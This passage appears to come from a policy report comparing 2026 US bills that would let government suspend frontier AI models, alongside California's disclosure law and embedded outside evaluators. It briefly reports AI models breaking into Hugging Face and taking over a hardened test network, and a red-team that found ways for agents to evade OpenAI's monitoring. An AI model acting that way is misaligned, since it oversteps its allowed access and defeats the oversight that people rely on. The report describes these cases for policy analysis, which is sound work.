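The MAX case suggests that company staff could safely do much of the routine testing, but that the authority should examine anything new or potentially catastrophic itself and decide what belongs in that category. Boeing failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety, so the software got less attention than it needed. Developers should also have to report every important change and every alarming internal test, including tests that no rule required. An employee who acts for the authority needs a way to reach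 it without going through a manager who wants to launch on time.

Defenders of delegation reply that the FAA might have accepted Boeing's assumptions about pilots even if it had done all the work itself. That is possible, because those assumptions were standard in the industry. But the agency never had a fair chance to question them, because its key engineers did not know how powerful MCAS had become. Independent inspectors would also have needed expertise, since an honest inspector who didn't know what a single failed sensor could do would approve the aircraft as readily as a compromised one.

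A second authority can sometimes notice problems that the first has missed or is reluctant to admit. China, the EU and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA, which had originally certified it. AISI could provide a similar check on American AI models if Washington and the developers keep giving it access.

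## US bills that would let government block a release

Most of the main AI bills before Congress in 2026 would let the government stop a model in an emergency. None would clearly require developers to get official approval before releasing one. On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026). Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) the same day, with Republican Nathaniel Moran. A group of senators has been negotiating a third bill, and Anthropic has privately given lawmakers a draft of its own.

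The senators have not published the text of their draft. The table's entries for it come from Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The entries for Anthropic's draft come from CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

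| | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties fall on the largest | Developers of the most advanced models | Companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems costing over $100 million in computing | Developers of very large models with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending |
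| Who tests | The developer; for the largest, also a licensed verifier | The developer; government auditors could test too | No testing required | The developer and a registered evaluator |
| What must be shown | An imminent catastrophic risk | Reasonable precautions, if the commerce secretary asks for proof | That an incident has already happened | A foreseeable, imminent risk of mass harm |
| Who decides | The commerce secretary, with court review later | Not settled; federal courts would have a role | The homeland security secretary | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
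| Does release wait for a decision? | No | Not settled | No | No |
| Effect on state law | Blocks state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks | Blocks state laws on certain risks | None | Overrides some state laws |

The AI Kill Switch Act would create a recall power, since officials could use it only after something had gone wrong. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would let government stop a model before its release if somebody found the danger in time, but the developer could launch while testing continued. The Senate draft might come closer to pre-market approval because the developer would have to prove that it was taking care, though reportedly only when asked.

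An older Senate proposal, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, went further. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced it in 2024, and it would have created a review office in the Commerce Department. According to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan, the most advanced models would have been evaluated before deployment, in a process similar to the national security reviews of foreign investments.

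### How the FRONTIER Act's emergency order would work

The FRONTIER Act would apply to developers above a computing threshold ten times the one the EU uses for systemic risk. They would have to publish a report when they release a model and tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning about a critical safety incident. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months.

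The verifier judges whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A negative finding does not stop sales. The developer has 14 days to say how it will respond to the recommended fixes. The bill sets no penalty for declining them, though the Commerce Department could require some of them by regulation. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

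The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The power over internal use matters because OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that helped break into Hugging Face.

The secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this if the danger was too pressing. After receiving the order, the developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have another 30 to hold it and decide. The provisional order would expire after 45 days at most. A final order could replace it for 90 days, and the secretary could renew that order by making a new finding based on current facts.

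Courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A suspension as short as the Commerce Department's export controls on Fable 5, which were lifted after 18 days, could therefore end without a judge looking at the evidence.

Even so, a developer would be much better protected than Anthropic was in June. The secretary would have to state the basis for the order and the criteria for lifting it, and describe any repair that would remove the danger. At the hearing, the government would have to share the information it had relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The bill would also stop the president and every agency from using another law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but an official who cited a lesser danger might still be able to use export controls.

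### A judge's order under Anthropic's draft

Suppose a company plans to launch a new model on 1 March. An evaluator registered with the Commerce Department begins a review on 1 February. On 10 February it finds that the model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, and that a simple jailbreak bypasses its safeguards. The evaluator finishes its assessment on 26 February and concludes that the risk is imminent.

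Under Anthropic's draft, as CNA describes it, the evaluator has 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the Commerce Department. It could therefore report on 1 March, the day of the launch and 19 days after the discovery, and the company does not have to wait for the report. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours would start when the verifier decided the risk was imminent, which could be well before it finished its report.

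The Commerce Department then decides whether to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. The company might argue in court that a novice would still need laboratory skills, that it has already fixed the jailbreak, or that nobody is known to be planning an attack. If the judge finds the risk foreseeable and imminent, the model comes off the market. If the department decides not to ask, no other federal agency may suspend the model.

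Requiring a judge's approval helps guard against political misuse, because an administration that disliked a company would have to convince someone it could not fire. The process could also be quick, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within days in urgent cases. But few judges know how to interpret a test of a model's biological skills, so much would depend on the quality of the Commerce Department's evidence. CAISI could supply that evidence if it had enough staff.

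Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft also serves Anthropic's interests. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would probably not have met the draft's test, because Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws.

### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft apply to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, even if no harm has happened yet. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading labs have recently disclosed caused losses on that scale, so a law that required such harm would not have applied to any of those incidents.

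The FRONTIER Act counts only harm from a single incident. If a model helped criminals carry out 100 separate attacks that each caused $20 million in damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come near the threshold. The AI Kill Switch Act sets lower thresholds of 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, but the harm must already have occurred.

Imminence may be a greater obstacle to blocking a release than the size of the harm. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending" but does not say how likely the catastrophe must be. If a model has a 2% chance of helping somebody start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the expected toll is 2,000 deaths, yet a court could easily find the danger too remote to be imminent.

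Capability tests rarely show that harm is imminent. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened network in every attempt, but under these bills, officials who wanted to suspend it would also have had to show that an attacker could get past OpenAI's safeguards and was likely to cause a catastrophe soon. Under a pre-market approval system, OpenAI would have had to provide evidence that its safeguards were good enough. If neither side can prove its case, the bills allow the model to stay on sale.

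Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act want the government to be able to act sooner. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked for more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident, including any loss of control over a model, involve no actual harm. Officials would therefore hear about many problems they had no power to correct.

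The AI Kill Switch Act avoids part of this problem because its triggers include a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system or pursuing goals its operator did not intend, even if no one is hurt. But the Act excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". The Hugging Face breach and the attacks by AISI's agents both began in tests, so a company could argue that neither counts. The published text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

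### California's disclosure law

California lawmakers first tried to restrict releases and later required disclosure instead. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). It would also have required outside audits and created a state board to oversee frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

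The following year Newsom signed SB 53, which has no such prohibition. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report on new models when they release them, and notify the state of serious incidents. The state can fine a company that breaks these rules or fails to follow its own published plan, but it cannot block a model over a bad test result.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the disclosure duties in the June draft of Obernolte and Trahan's plan closely tracked state laws. The FRONTIER Act adds licensed verifiers and emergency orders, neither of which is in California's SB 53.

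In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing new disclosure, auditing or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. States also could not require developers to obtain "certification" or "other approval" for those risks before releasing a model. California could therefore not create its own approval system for frontier models, even though the federal government would not have one either. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, and protect children from its harms.

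Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn a floor for AI safety into a "federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a document released with the draft, Trahan's office argued that the federal government could apply these standards better and noted that state attorneys general could still enforce them. Preempting state laws is a fair trade if the federal rules are at least as strict and officials enforce them. The risk is that a later administration could neglect enforcement, and states could not fill the gap with new laws.

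In September, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws urged AI companies to agree to slow development until safety research caught up, with independent checks on compliance, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Sen. Scott Wiener's office.

### What OpenAI and Amodei proposed

On the day Trump signed his June order for a voluntary review, OpenAI called for mandatory testing by CAISI before release. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework built around such a test and found that the framework never defined "severe risk," the term on which its rules for evaluation and liability depended. Vague terms can delay a law for years. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

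Compulsory testing would at least guarantee testing bodies access to models, a guarantee that no British or American body has now. It would also give CAISI a reason to ask for more money. But if developers could release their models whatever CAISI found, companies like OpenAI would still make the final decision.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the labs. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

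The waiting period would cover a company's internal use of a new model, which release rules miss. A company can use a model to speed up its own research long before customers see it, so a model with hidden faults could influence its successors while the public version was still under review. Sixty days would give evaluators far more time than AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra. However, the rule would need to define "much stronger", and inspectors would have to know which models each company was running internally.

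Amodei's plan is much tougher than the draft his company had given lawmakers by October. Under that draft, the government could halt a model only by proving in court that a catastrophe was imminent.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have already given some outside evaluators access without waiting for Congress to act. In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own employees, and compared them to the government examiners who work inside banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

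OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says that each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

These evaluators can find problems that a government tester with a few days of access would miss. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes three weeks of tests by a METR researcher and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group. They found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, and learned that the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models are trained by trial and error. OpenAI has since started monitoring those runs for its most capable models.

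But outsiders can't always check the evaluators' conclusions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from its models, examples withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Readers can't see those examples, so they have to trust METR's judgment. Companies can also restrict private evaluators or do without them, as the Associated Press noted.

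METR's staff at Anthropic have less power than bank examiners. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't send them away or negotiate the limits of their inspection. METR's staff are there by invitation, and nothing obliges Anthropic to delay a model because of what they find. The arrangements also cover only two developers. They could support an approval authority well, since people who know a company from the inside could tell officials where to look, but they can't replace one.

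### Who benefits and who escapes

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Large companies can afford lawyers and evaluators that start-ups can't, so they may benefit from rules that seem to burden them.

The FRONTIER Act addresses much of this objection by requiring outside verification only for the very largest developers. It also bars verifiers from depending on the AI industry and requires the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether they are independent. However, its revenue test would exempt from verification a laboratory that spends $20 billion on a powerful model but sells almost nothing, because a developer must pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds to count as very large. The emergency power would still apply to that laboratory,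 but officials would be less likely to learn of a danger in time.

Officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let developers train dangerous models with less computing power, as they have in the past, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

Regulatory capture can also produce rules that are too weak. Anthropic's draft would limit the government's power over Anthropic, and OpenAI's proposal would let OpenAI release products that CAISI had warned about. That does not make either proposal bad, since companies understand the technology and Anthropic had good reason to want a fairer process after June. Still, lawmakers should be more suspicious of clauses that restrict officials than of clauses that add work for developers.

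Foreign models are harder to control. Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3 are catching up quickly with American ones, and officials were already debating in August whether to restrict them, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Suspending an American model would push some customers towards these alternatives. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could apply to copies of the suspended model and to models trained on its answers. It could also bind people who knowingly helped the developer evade the order, but it could not delete weights from a computer in another country.

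The bill would also let a developer publish weights without waiting. It treats publication as a major change that requires a new report, but the developer may publish the report and the weights at the same time.

The thresholds also have defenders. In June the Commerce Department suspended two models over a jailbreak that may have given attackers little new help, and a low threshold would make such decisions easier to repeat. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring much more evidence for a long suspension than for a short delay or a limit on who may use a model. It would not have to require proof of an imminent catastrophe for every action.

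### Prospects after the elections

By early December Congress had passed none of these proposals. The FRONTIER Act was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the parts of his wider AI package could reach a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

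Democrats then won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would override state laws only if they were less strict than the federal law. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, which is close to Amodei's concern.

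Bills that have not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. A Democratic House could pass Trahan's version without Republican votes, but the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to vote with the Democrats.

President Trump is a bigger obstacle. In September he said existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign a bill with new AI rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even with every Democrat in favour, the bill would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trahan may get a stronger bill through the House without Obernolte, but she would probably need Republicans like him to make it law while Trump is president.
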